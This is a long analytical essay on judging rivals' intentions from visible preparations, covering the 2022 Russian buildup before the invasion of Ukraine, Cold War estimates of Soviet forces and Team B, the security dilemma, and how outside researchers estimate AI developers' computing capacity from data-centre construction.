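On 3 December the *Washington Post* published an American estimate that about 75,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine, fewer than in the spring. It also reported Russian plans for an offensive by 175,000 troops in 100 battalion tactical groups, the Russian army's mixed units of infantry, armour and artillery. By 23 January the Center for Defense Strategies, a Ukrainian think tank, counted about 127,000 troops and noted that the number had not risen since April. On 5 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Buildup Along the Ukrainian Border*, American officials said that Russia already had 70 per cent of the forces it would need for a full-scale invasion, with 83 battalion groups in place and 14 more on their way. A week later the Center counted 87 groups and about 147,000 personnel, including sailors and airmen.

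The troops' location changed more than their number. Isachenkov (2022) reported in *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions* that Russia began moving units from its far east to Belarus in January. Moscow said the units were there for joint drills, but Belarus also offers the shortest route to Kyiv. British officials were already worried because some prominent units that had exercised in Belarus in September had stayed there, along with large stocks of ammunition.

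On 28 January, Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022) cited three American officials who said Russia had also moved medical supplies, including blood, near Ukraine. CNN soon cited two more who said much the same. Ukraine's defence ministry said the story was unconfirmed and suggested that it might be part of Russia's psychological warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*. All five officials may have been relying on the same intelligence, so CNN's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

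The degree of secrecy did little to distinguish the two buildups. Moscow explained its troop movements less in the autumn, but people again filmed them and satellites photographed them. But Russian leaders hid their decision to invade well. Gustafson and colleagues write that the invasion surprised even some members of the Russian government and armed forces.

### How Washington and London reached their judgment

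*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, is the fullest account of the American judgment. It relies heavily on interviews that participants gave to journalists between 2022 and 2026, including for an investigation Shaun Walker published in the *Guardian* in February 2026. Most of these participants had forecast the invasion correctly, and they may remember their early reasoning as firmer than it was.

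Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, later said she had believed in April 2021 that President Putin was considering some military action, perhaps a limited incursion. Concern faded after Putin met President Biden in June. In September, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that Russia's annual exercise was larger than the previous year's and had an unusual mix of forces. The agency's director called this a "pretty significant tell".

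In mid-October Biden's advisers laid out the evidence for him in the Oval Office. Satellite images showed the troops, and other evidence indicated that Russia was stockpiling munitions and food where they were stationed. Much of the remaining intelligence came from intercepted communications and human sources. The advisers described an attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground would support tanks. Two forces from the north would take Kyiv within days, and Russian military intelligence would remove President Zelensky and install a friendly government. Some administration officials still thought that Russia was only trying to intimidate Ukraine, but British intelligence agreed with the American judgment.

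The forecast of a large attack on several fronts must have depended mainly on intelligence about Russian plans rather than troop counts, because even in December fewer than half of the expected 175,000 troops had arrived. Analysts could then test that intelligence against the visible preparations. If Russia was carrying out a genuine plan, the number of battalion groups should have risen towards 100. By 5 February American officials counted 97 in place or on their way.

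The match between the plan and the force Russia assembled was good evidence that the plan was real, but weaker evidence that Russia had decided to attack, because a government using the plan to frighten Ukraine might have assembled the same force. American officials disagreed about whether Putin had decided. William Burns, the CIA's director, returned from Moscow in early November believing that Putin had made up his mind. In December Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that Putin had not yet decided.

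The next important evidence came in the last week before the invasion, when American agencies said they had intelligence that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*. Biden announced that he was "convinced" an attack was coming. Even then, nobody could say which day it would begin. Officials had suggested 20 January and 16 February, and some sources expected an attack before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February.

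### The allies who doubted it

In mid-November Haines briefed the ambassadors of all thirty NATO countries. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors accepted her assessment. French and German officials asked why Russia would invade, and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had there. Others thought the buildup was an exercise or a threat, or expected a limited attack at most. The United States showed its allies some more evidence but held back most of the raw intelligence to protect its sources. The allies had reason to be wary, since they remembered the faulty American assessments before the Iraq War.

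After a month of briefings, the governments reached a sensible compromise that they would all start planning for a Russian invasion, even if they still disagreed about whether it would happen.

France's military intelligence service had a clear picture of the Russian forces, its new director later said, but disagreed about what they would do. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said his services had thought that conquering Ukraine "would have a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Intelligence from allies persuaded them only on the evening before the attack. Bruno Kahl, the head of German foreign intelligence, reportedly told Burns that there would be no invasion. Kahl was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

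Ukrainian officials were divided. In November the head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, publicly forecast an attack in January or February, which was nearly right. Zelensky and his closest advisers thought Putin was bluffing. They also had a reason to play down the danger, because talk of war was damaging the economy, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion. It is therefore hard to tell how much of what Zelensky said in public reflected what he expected to happen. The army's commander wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance.

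Even Ukrainians who expected fighting mostly expected it in Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had fought Russian-backed separatists since 2014. They thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, partly because the ground there seemed poor for an offensive. Gustafson and colleagues report that Russian forces outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1 when the invasion began.

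Many outside analysts expected something less than a full invasion. On 9 December the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, suggested that Russia might be trying to force concessions from the West (reported in Ponomarenko, *US think tank*, 2021). On 27 January the Critical Threats Project judged in *Putin’s Likely Course of Action in Ukraine* (2022) that Russia was significantly more likely to conduct an air and missile campaign than to launch an invasion to seize Kyiv and other large areas.

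### The argument from insufficient force

The doubters' best argument was that Russia had too few troops. Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and Pavliuchyk made this argument in *How likely is large-scale war in Ukraine?*, published for the Center for Defense Strategies in January 2022. They estimated that Russia would need several hundred thousand trained troops to capture all or most of Ukraine, plus reserves and enough fuel and ammunition for a long campaign. Russia had assembled 127,000, and they saw no mobilisation that could supply the rest.

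Holding the country would be even harder. Russian troops would face a hostile population that included many people with combat experience, and sanctions would damage the Russian economy. Zagorodnyuk and colleagues concluded that the operation had no chance of a good outcome for Russia and would be "politically suicidal" for the Kremlin. They argued that Putin and his circle would not attempt it if they could still think rationally.

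Other analysts reasoned similarly. An analysis published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the 127,000 Russians with a reported 125,000 Ukrainian troops in the east of the country alone and concluded that an invasion force should be at least three times as large. Sunhurovskyi, in *Four Stages. Does Russia Plan a Large-Scale Aggression Against Ukraine?*, also thought a large-scale attack unlikely if the Russian leadership assessed the situation rationally.

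The think tank had named some observations that would count against its forecast. In January it had seen no evidence that Russian medical services were ready and no tested system of wartime command. By 12 February, Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and colleagues (2022), in *Can Ukraine really be invaded?*, reported that the troops had medical and logistical units with them and that a joint command was working in Russia and Belarus. They still said their overall assessment had not changed, because the hundreds of thousands of troops had not appeared. They read the American warnings partly as an attempt to restrain Putin by showing him that his plans were known. This described American policy fairly, but it gave them a reason to discount the intelligence behind the warnings.

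The analysts were largely right about how difficult an invasion would be, and they were right that this force could not conquer Ukraine and hold it. Russia failed to take Kyiv or replace the Ukrainian government. By August 2023, American officials privately estimated Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. The analysts were too optimistic about the south, where Russian troops quickly seized a good deal of territory.

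The American forecasters made almost the opposite mistake, foreseeing the invasion but expecting Kyiv to fall within days. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes expert judgments of the two armies as "wildly at variance with reality", and Haines and other senior officials later admitted that they had been wrong to expect a quick Russian victory. Expecting that victory may have helped the forecasters predict the invasion, because it is easier to believe that a leader will start a war if you think he will win it.

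### Why Russian leaders judged the difficulty differently

According to Gustafson and colleagues, American officials assessed in October 2021 that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. The plan made sense on that assumption. If the government fled and most Ukrainians accepted a new one, Russia would not need several hundred thousand soldiers to hold the country. Some Russian troops packed dress uniforms for a victory parade.

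The paper traces this confidence to Putin's view that Ukraine was not a real nation, and to a system in which people rarely contradicted him. Just before the war, Russian intelligence had found discontent with Ukrainian politics, and Putin seems to have read this as willingness to accept Russian rule. In NATO armies, the staff examines what the enemy might do before the commander chooses a plan, whereas Russian officers mostly work out how to carry out a plan the commander has already chosen. The paper infers these failings partly from how badly the invasion went. But the small force, the uniforms and the early attempt to seize an airport near Kyiv all fit an expectation that Ukraine would collapse quickly.

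The doubters had therefore judged whether an invasion would lead to a long war, when their forecast depended on whether Putin expected one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Putin will invade if he expects a quick collapse, and a 2 per cent chance if he expects a long war. If the analyst is 90 per cent sure that Putin expects a long war, the probability of an invasion is about 10 per cent. If the analyst thinks the two expectations are equally likely, it is 41 per cent. Both results stay the same even if the analyst is certain that the war would in fact be long.

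Kent's estimators had assumed in 1962 that Khrushchev would see the risks in Cuba as they did. Zagorodnyuk and colleagues came closer to avoiding this mistake. In January they wrote that Russia might consider a blockade of Kyiv worth heavy losses, and they urged Ukraine to make defending the capital its highest priority. In February they added that Kremlin strategists would expect Ukraine to be easier to control if Russia took the capital. They rejected this reasoning as the product of an authoritarian mindset. It was probably a bad reason to invade, but the people deciding whether to invade had that mindset.

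### How a framework shaped the reading of the buildup

Analysts in January 2022 also interpreted the buildup differently depending on how they thought Russia generally used its army. Those who thought Russia often staged military demonstrations to intimidate its opponents could treat the new troops as another demonstration. Events the previous spring supported this view, since Russia had massed a similar number of troops and then withdrawn most of them.

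Another analyst might have started with the steps an army must take before an offensive and asked how many Russia had completed. The stocks of ammunition and the units arriving in Belarus would then look like progress towards an attack. This approach is better for warning, because each new preparation can change the estimate. An analyst using the first approach can too easily explain every preparation as an attempt to make the threat more convincing, as believers in a German ultimatum did in 1941.

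An analyst who lists the steps must still judge intentions. The Ukrainian think tank's list included mobilisation and strategic reserves because the think tank had in mind the conquest and occupation of most of the country. A list for a rapid seizure of Kyiv would have been shorter, and Russia had completed much of it by mid-February. Analysts should therefore write a separate list for each operation the rival might attempt, including those that seem foolish.

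### Grabo's argument without the secret sources

Grabo would have had strong grounds to warn of an attack in early 2022. Estonia's foreign intelligence service called the buildup Russia's largest in thirty years, and it included the supplies and medical support that she told analysts to look for. It had also lasted months without an adequate innocent explanation. But the spring 2021 buildup had been the largest since 2014, so a government that warned of attack based on size alone would have warned then too.

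The case can't show how well governments could have predicted the invasion from visible preparations alone, because those that forecast it also had intelligence about Russian plans. A rough comparison is French military intelligence, which saw the forces clearly but had less access to that intelligence, and was wrong about whether Russia would invade until the evening before. This suggests that a clear view of a buildup may not be enough to predict an invasion, though France heard the American conclusions and might have weighed the same preparations differently.

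The invasion exposes a weakness in Grabo's five questions for judging whether a government will use force. Two of them are whether force could achieve the objective and whether the government has enough force to do it. A careful analyst in January 2022 could have answered no to both and, by her rule, judged an attack less likely. Both questions need to be about what the rival's leaders believe, which is harder to find out than how many troops they have.

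Some evidence about Putin's beliefs was public. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians belonged to a single nation. The historian Anne Applebaum called it "essentially a call to arms", and Jones writes that American officials took it as a sign that his thinking had changed. A leader who believed the essay might well have expected Ukrainians to put up little resistance, and would then have had less reason to think his army too small, though the essay did not prove that he would invade.

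## Reading long-term aims from armaments

In early 2022 governments wanted to know what Russia would do within weeks. They also try to judge what a rival wants over ten or twenty years, and they often use its armaments as evidence. Suppose Arda doubles its army over a decade without calling up reservists or moving anything towards the river. Belmar's ministers would like to know whether Arda hopes to conquer their country one day, because the answer affects how much to spend on their own army and whether a treaty would be worth signing.

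Armaments are much weaker evidence of long-term aims than a mobilisation is of a coming attack. A government that mobilises trucks needed for the harvest can't keep them for long, so it must soon attack, get what it wants or send them back, but it can keep a large army for generations without fighting. Weapons also serve many purposes. A warship can blockade a port or escort merchant ships, and ministers may have ordered it mainly to keep a shipyard open.

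Analysts are also slower to discover mistakes about long-term aims. They will know by July whether a forecast of a June invasion was right, but ten peaceful years won't disprove a claim that Arda wants to dominate the region, because Arda may still be waiting.

### The security dilemma

Arda may have doubled its army because it fears Belmar. In a *security dilemma*, the steps a state takes to protect itself tend to make other states less secure, so they arm in turn. Belmar sees a larger army across the river and enlarges its own, which seems to confirm Arda's fear.

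The right response depends on whether Belmar faces a greedy state or an insecure one, a distinction Glaser (2024) draws in *Fear Factor*. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state through military strength and a display of resolve, but the same measures may frighten an insecure state into arming further.

Arda's larger army is only weak evidence that it plans a conquest. Suppose Belmar's analysts initially put the chance of such a plan at 25 per cent. They think Arda would double its army with a probability of 0.9 if it had the plan, and 0.6 if it had no plan but was afraid. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the estimate rises only to 33 per cent. If Belmar has recently enlarged its own army, a frightened Arda is more likely to respond, perhaps with a probability of 0.85, and the estimate rises only to 26 per cent.

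Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American estimators during the Cold War hardly ever took into account that American programmes, and even the estimates themselves, could influence what the Soviet Union built. They treated Soviet aims and forces as fixed facts to discover.

### Telling offensive forces from defensive ones

Belmar could learn more if Arda's choice of weapons revealed their purpose. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can safely reveal its motives this way only if offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If defence is much stronger, even a state that hopes to expand later has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little. A peaceful state would have to make large concessions to stand out. If attack is much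 stronger, a state that gives up its offensive weapons may be unable to protect itself.

The first condition is hard to meet. Governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to separate offensive from defensive weapons and failed, as the political scientist Sebastian Rosato points out in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015). He adds that great powers need a mix of weapons because they have many missions, whatever they would like to signal.

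The distinction between offensive and defensive forces is clearest when a force can do only one of the two jobs. Fortifications and fixed coastal guns cannot be used to invade, and an army without bridging equipment or supply units cannot go far beyond its border. Tanks are harder to classify because a defender needs them to counterattack. Nuclear missiles are harder still because a state can use the same missile to retaliate or to strike first. Large numbers of very accurate missiles, however, are more useful for destroying an opponent's missiles in their silos.

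Even bomb shelters can seem threatening, because a government that expects its people to survive retaliation may be more willing to start a war. In the 1970s US Air Force intelligence argued that Soviet civil defence had already put the United States at a serious disadvantage, while the State Department called it a "prudent hedge". CIA studies later estimated that a nuclear war would immediately kill about 85 million Soviet citizens if the country was unprepared, and about 15 million if it had filled its shelters and evacuated its cities. The agency concluded that civil defence would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a high risk of nuclear war. The estimates of deaths help in judging whether it would, but they can't show what Soviet leaders believed about their own shelters.

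### American estimates of Soviet forces

Stech warned that a forecast of an adversary's forces may already contain an assumption about its intentions, as American forecasts of Soviet missiles did. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American agencies had little information about its missile programme and tended to assume the worst. That December, they estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

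In the 1960s the estimators made the opposite error. The 1964 estimate projected 400 to 700 missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. By 1965 the estimators were explicitly assuming that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred protected missiles could provide. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also said it wanted to deter and had chosen to build more than 1,000.

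When the Soviet force outgrew these forecasts, American analysts began to reconsider what Soviet leaders wanted. Some reconsideration was sensible, since the assumption of a small deterrent had proved wrong. But a larger force than expected could mean that Soviet leaders wanted superiority, or only that they wanted to match the United States and the forecasts had been too low.

The estimators also misread Soviet weapons because they judged them by American priorities. They focused mainly on missiles and bombers that could reach the United States, and in 1960 they thought the Soviet Union would need about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, but it built 709. They were puzzled that Moscow spent so much on air defences that could not stop American strategic bombers, and some concluded that one of these systems must secretly be meant to shoot down missiles. Soviet planners also worried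 about the aircraft that the United States, its allies and other countries kept close to Soviet borders.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s the official estimators judged that Soviet leaders wanted at least equality with the United States and would take some advantage if they could get it. Several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this was complacent. William Colby, the CIA's director, rejected their proposal for a competing estimate, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976. A panel of outside critics, known as Team B and led by Richard Pipes, received the same data as the estimators and wrote its own report on Soviet objectives.

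Team B concluded that the Soviet buildup "certainly exceeds any requirement for mutual deterrence". It judged that Soviet leaders might well expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. It also thought economic constraints were unlikely to slow Soviet strategic programmes.

Much of Team B's evidence turned out to be wrong. It expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It overestimated the accuracy of the newest large missiles and predicted a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. Soviet leaders had also just slowed the growth of their military spending. CIA analysts found in 1982 that it had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1976, instead of the 4 to 5 per cent they had estimated, and that spending on weapons had barely grown at all.

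The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. The United States then put several warheads on each missile, and in 1980 it still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000. If a buildup of that size proved that a state wanted more than deterrence, then the United States wanted more than deterrence too.

Garthoff writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He is not a neutral judge, because he worked on CIA estimates himself and later on arms control, which some of Team B's sponsors opposed. But the official estimators, like this hard-line panel, were too alarmed. Every year from 1974 to 1986, they overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

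The later evidence shows what the Soviet Union built much more clearly than what its leaders wanted. Garthoff points out that ten years after Team B predicted a bolder Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev was offering radical disarmament. This is strong evidence against the forecast, but weaker evidence about the aims of Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country in 1976, because Gorbachev was a new leader with different ideas. There is no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war, but Garthoff concedes that even now nobody can fully settle the question.

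In December 1980 the American military intelligence chiefs wrote that Soviet leaders were confident the strategic balance had shifted in their favour. The next year the KGB began RYAN, its search for signs of a Western surprise attack. However frightened Soviet leaders were, a government that felt secure in its superiority would be unlikely to start such a search.

### When missing evidence counts as proof

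American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. A working system would have threatened American missile submarines. Garthoff reports that Team B took the lack of evidence as ominous, and that the threat never arose.

Secrecy could explain why analysts have found no sign of a programme, but the lack of signs is not usually evidence that one exists. As with Belmar's search for signs that Arda had issued live ammunition, finding nothing should lower the estimated probability, though only slightly if the analysts would probably have missed a programme that did exist. If the rival could hide every trace, the estimate should not change.

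The estimate should rise only if silence is more likely when the programme exists than when it doesn't. For example, if Arda's physicists published forty papers a year on detecting submarines and then suddenly stopped, Belmar would have some reason to suspect that the work had become secret. But its analysts would have to know about the forty papers first. Otherwise they could treat a discovery and a failed search as equally alarming, as the Stasi did when it listed both a rise and a fall in travel to West Berlin as signs of war.

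A gap in visible activity can also have innocent or alarming explanations. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing its intercontinental missile for a long period. US Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union had a working missile and was already deploying it, while the CIA, the army and the navy thought the missile had unsolved problems. By 1961 better evidence, mainly satellite photographs, had shown that the Air Force was wrong.

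### How leaders and intelligence agencies judge aims

Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of which evidence observers use to judge a rival's long-term aims. The capabilities thesis predicts that they will look at changes in the rival's military strength. The behaviour thesis predicts that they will look at other costly actions, such as signing an arms treaty or invading a weaker country. Her own selective attention thesis predicts that leaders will use different evidence from intelligence agencies.

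On her account, leaders begin with beliefs about the rival and give more weight to evidence that fits them. They are also more impressed by vivid information, such as a meeting with the rival's leader, than by a table of missile counts. Intelligence agencies spend much of their effort counting weapons, so they tend to judge intentions by those counts too.

She tested these explanations on American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and during President Reagan's second term, and on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Using interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 archival documents, she checked whether observers changed their minds when each kind of evidence changed, and whether they cited that evidence as their reason. Two of the cases should have favoured the rival theories. German forces grew at an unprecedented rate in the 1930s, which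 should have dominated British judgments if capabilities mattered most, and Gorbachev took several steps that required great sacrifices and should have reassured American observers. Yarhi-Milo nonetheless found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two theses.

During the Carter years, people could choose their evidence about Soviet intentions. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting strategic arms, and in December it invaded Afghanistan. An adviser who already distrusted Moscow could treat the treaty as a trick and the invasion as proof of hostile aims, while a more trusting colleague could take the treaty seriously. U.S. intelligence agencies also reported that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy about four-fifths of American silo-based missiles.

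The evidence about intelligence agencies is harder to interpret. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that the agencies' assessments in the Carter case fit both her thesis and the capabilities thesis, so the case can't show whether agencies used weapons counts out of habit or because the counts were good evidence. Her choice of documents may also have affected the result. One of the two main series of American estimates she used dealt with Soviet strategic forces, and the British reports came from the military Chiefs of Staff. She read only the passages on intentions in the American estimates, but the people who wrote those estimates were already thinking about weapons.

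Garthoff's history suggests the pattern also varied over time. In the 1950s, American estimates of Soviet intentions changed mainly because of international events, Stalin's death and Soviet behaviour. In the 1970s, when Soviet forces were growing fast, the debate about Soviet aims followed the one about weapons.

None of this shows whether leaders or agencies judged better. Yarhi-Milo deliberately left that question out, because she would first have had to establish what German and Soviet leaders intended. The agencies' figures could also be wrong. In 1983 the agencies discovered that they had overestimated Soviet missile accuracy, and soon afterwards they postponed the predicted threat to American silos by ten years.

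### Rosato's scepticism

Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions, meaning their plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He first notes that only a few people know these plans, and they have reasons to hide them. A state may want to appear peaceful while it plans aggression, or to appear dangerous when it has no such plans.

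Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and he rejects each kind. Knowing a state's goals is not enough, because a state that wants only security may try to destroy its rivals to get it. Goals are also hard to establish, and scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or dominance. Large arms cuts could reassure other states, but they are rare because they leave a state vulnerable. International institutions can't force powerful members to obey their rules. A state's past conduct is a good guide only if its leaders and circumstances stay the same.

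Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present plans would not reveal its future ones, since new leaders may take over or the old ones may change their minds. This matters when judging long-term aims from the size of an arsenal. Warships and missiles last for decades, so the government that uses them may not be the one that ordered them.

In a later book, Rosato examined five relationships that supposedly involved trust, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War, and found mistrust in all of them. According to *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan's (2023) review of the book, Britain stopped competing with the United States because it lacked the resources to compete everywhere, not because it trusted the Americans. Irfan finds the theory convincing but asks how a state can have intentions when these exist in the minds of individual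 leaders.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, published replies to Rosato's article. Glaser and Andrew Kydd had already treated changes in a state's military strength as possible signals of its motives in earlier books. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain that the more optimistic scholars in this debate believe a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be credible but not so much that it is too dangerous to make. They also point out that there has been little empirical research on how states reassure one another.

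Rosato is probably right that such gestures can't produce confidence, but governments rarely need it. If an arms treaty with effective inspections lowers Belmar's estimate that Arda plans a conquest from 40 per cent to 10, Belmar can reasonably spend less on its army, even though it still isn't sure. Rosato concludes that fierce competition between the United States and a fully risen China is virtually inevitable, but that follows only if states treat a small chance of hostility much like a large one. The United States does not do this with Britain and France, whose nuclear weapons could destroy its cities.

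### What this means for Grabo's claim

Most of Rosato's argument does not apply to Grabo's claim about extraordinary buildups, which was only that an attack could be judged probable. Changing intentions are also less of a problem over a few weeks. Soviet leaders made their final decision to invade Czechoslovakia only days beforehand, but their goal of stopping the reforms had not changed all summer. Rosato's dismissal of behaviour as evidence concerns arms cuts, weapons purchases, institutions and past conduct, not an army that has called up reservists and moved its ammunition forward.

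His warning about deception does apply, because a government can disguise an attack as an exercise or a bluff as an attack. Long-term judgments also affect short-term warning. The first of Grabo's five questions was whether leaders are committed to an objective, and an analyst's initial estimate of how likely an attack is depends partly on the answer. Belmar's analysts may explain away the pontoons if they have been convinced for ten years that Arda is peaceful, or mistake an ordinary exercise for an invasion if they have been convinced for that long that it wants conquest.

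### Reading China's military growth

American and Chinese officials already infer each other's long-term aims from forces and alliances. American officials ask what China's growing forces are for, while Chinese officials, in a phrase Yarhi-Milo quotes, have described American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". More Chinese ships in the western Pacific are consistent with both a plan to dominate the region and fear of an American blockade.

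Yoder's *How credible are China's foreign policy signals?* finds that optimists among outside observers tend to believe China's cooperative gestures and dismiss its uncooperative acts as unrepresentative, while pessimists tend to dismiss the gestures as deception. Yoder attributes this disagreement to the lack of systematic criteria for deciding which signals are credible. Without such criteria, each side can fit almost any new event into its existing view.

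Analysts could partly correct this by deciding in advance what each theory predicts. To conquer Taiwan, China would need enough ships to land and supply a large army. It would have much less need for such ships to protect its trade. If China built far more of them than any other plausible purpose required, that would be better evidence for the pessimists' view than the overall size of its navy. It would suggest that China wanted to be able to invade, perhaps only if Taiwan declared independence, but it would not show that China had decided to do so.

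## What computing capacity reveals about AI developers and states

An AI developer produces a model, such as the one behind a chatbot, by *training* it, which takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Using the finished model to answer users' questions, called *inference*, also takes chips. *Compute* is the processing capacity used for both. Companies house it in data centres that can draw as much power as a city, so outsiders can estimate how much there is, much as they can estimate the number of divisions on a border. They also want to know what it is for. A developer may want more paying customers or a better model, or it may want AI systems to take over AI research, which could make progress much faster and harder for others to follow.

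### What outsiders can observe

Construction is the easiest part to see, because a large data centre covers a lot of land and needs cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Local authorities often publish the permits. Listed companies report their capital spending, and job advertisements reveal some of their hiring.

Sales records help too, because only a few firms can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners.

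Some chips don't reach their stated destination. In its work on smuggling, Epoch AI reports that US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. Even an accurate sales record may show who owns a chip without showing where it is.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find data centres through company announcements, news reports and social media, and sometimes by accident. While studying one of Meta's data centres, they noticed others nearby that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft. If they know only which county a site is in, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and for buildings that resemble the company's other data centres.

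Analysts compare images of a data center taken months apart to see when builders cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners usually need a permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Companies sometimes announce how many chips a data center has.

The calculation usually starts from the cooling equipment, because the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they apply a formula:

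*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

IT power is the power available to the computing hardware, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implied almost exactly the same capacity.

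To estimate the number of chips, the researchers divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. For example, if a chip draws 1,000 watts and the other equipment raises that to 1,740 watts (Epoch AI's usual factor is 1.74), 174 MW will support about 100,000 chips. The researchers often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying three months earlier. They express the result in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

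These estimates can be badly wrong. Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be double or half what the model predicts. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the predictions fell between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but the researchers had used those same cases to adjust the model, so the range probably understates its error. More cautiously, they expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

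Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside. The researchers therefore compare sources when they can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat all of this work.

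Epoch AI put its database's coverage at 46 per cent of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. A site missing from the database is more likely to be small, or in a country that publishes few permits, than to be secret.

### What the largest sites show

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the New Carlisle site shared by Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Abilene site had about 824 MW, slightly more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. If the New Carlisle estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, the true capacity might be between 740 and 1,450 MW, so Colossus 2 could easily be larger. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should overtake both if it reaches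 its planned 2,263 MW in 2028.

New Carlisle would have cost about $39 billion at Epoch AI's rough rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Investment in computing infrastructure had doubled as a share of American GDP, reaching 1.4 per cent in the first quarter.

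Grabo's argument about armies also applies to companies, which would not ordinarily spend this much on capacity they did not expect to use. The spending is good evidence that they are committed to much more computing, but weaker evidence of any particular plan, partly because so many companies are doing the same thing. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, so a data centre twice the size of last year's largest is no longer unusual.

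Money spent on chips is also easier to recover than the cost of a mobilisation. A company that changes its plans can rent out its chips, but a government that calls up reservists at harvest time can't recover the lost harvest.

### One facility with several uses

In April 2024, Musk's company xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis into Colossus 1, and by September the site had compute equal to 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). By July 2025 it had the equivalent of 276,000. When Musk unveiled the cluster, people took it as one of the clearest signs that xAI meant to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

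In May 2026 one of those competitors, Anthropic, agreed to use the whole facility. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* presented the agreement as good news for customers. The company doubled the five-hour limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers and raised the limits for many software developers. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using the site for inference, and that its mix of chip types had made it inefficient for training xAI's models.

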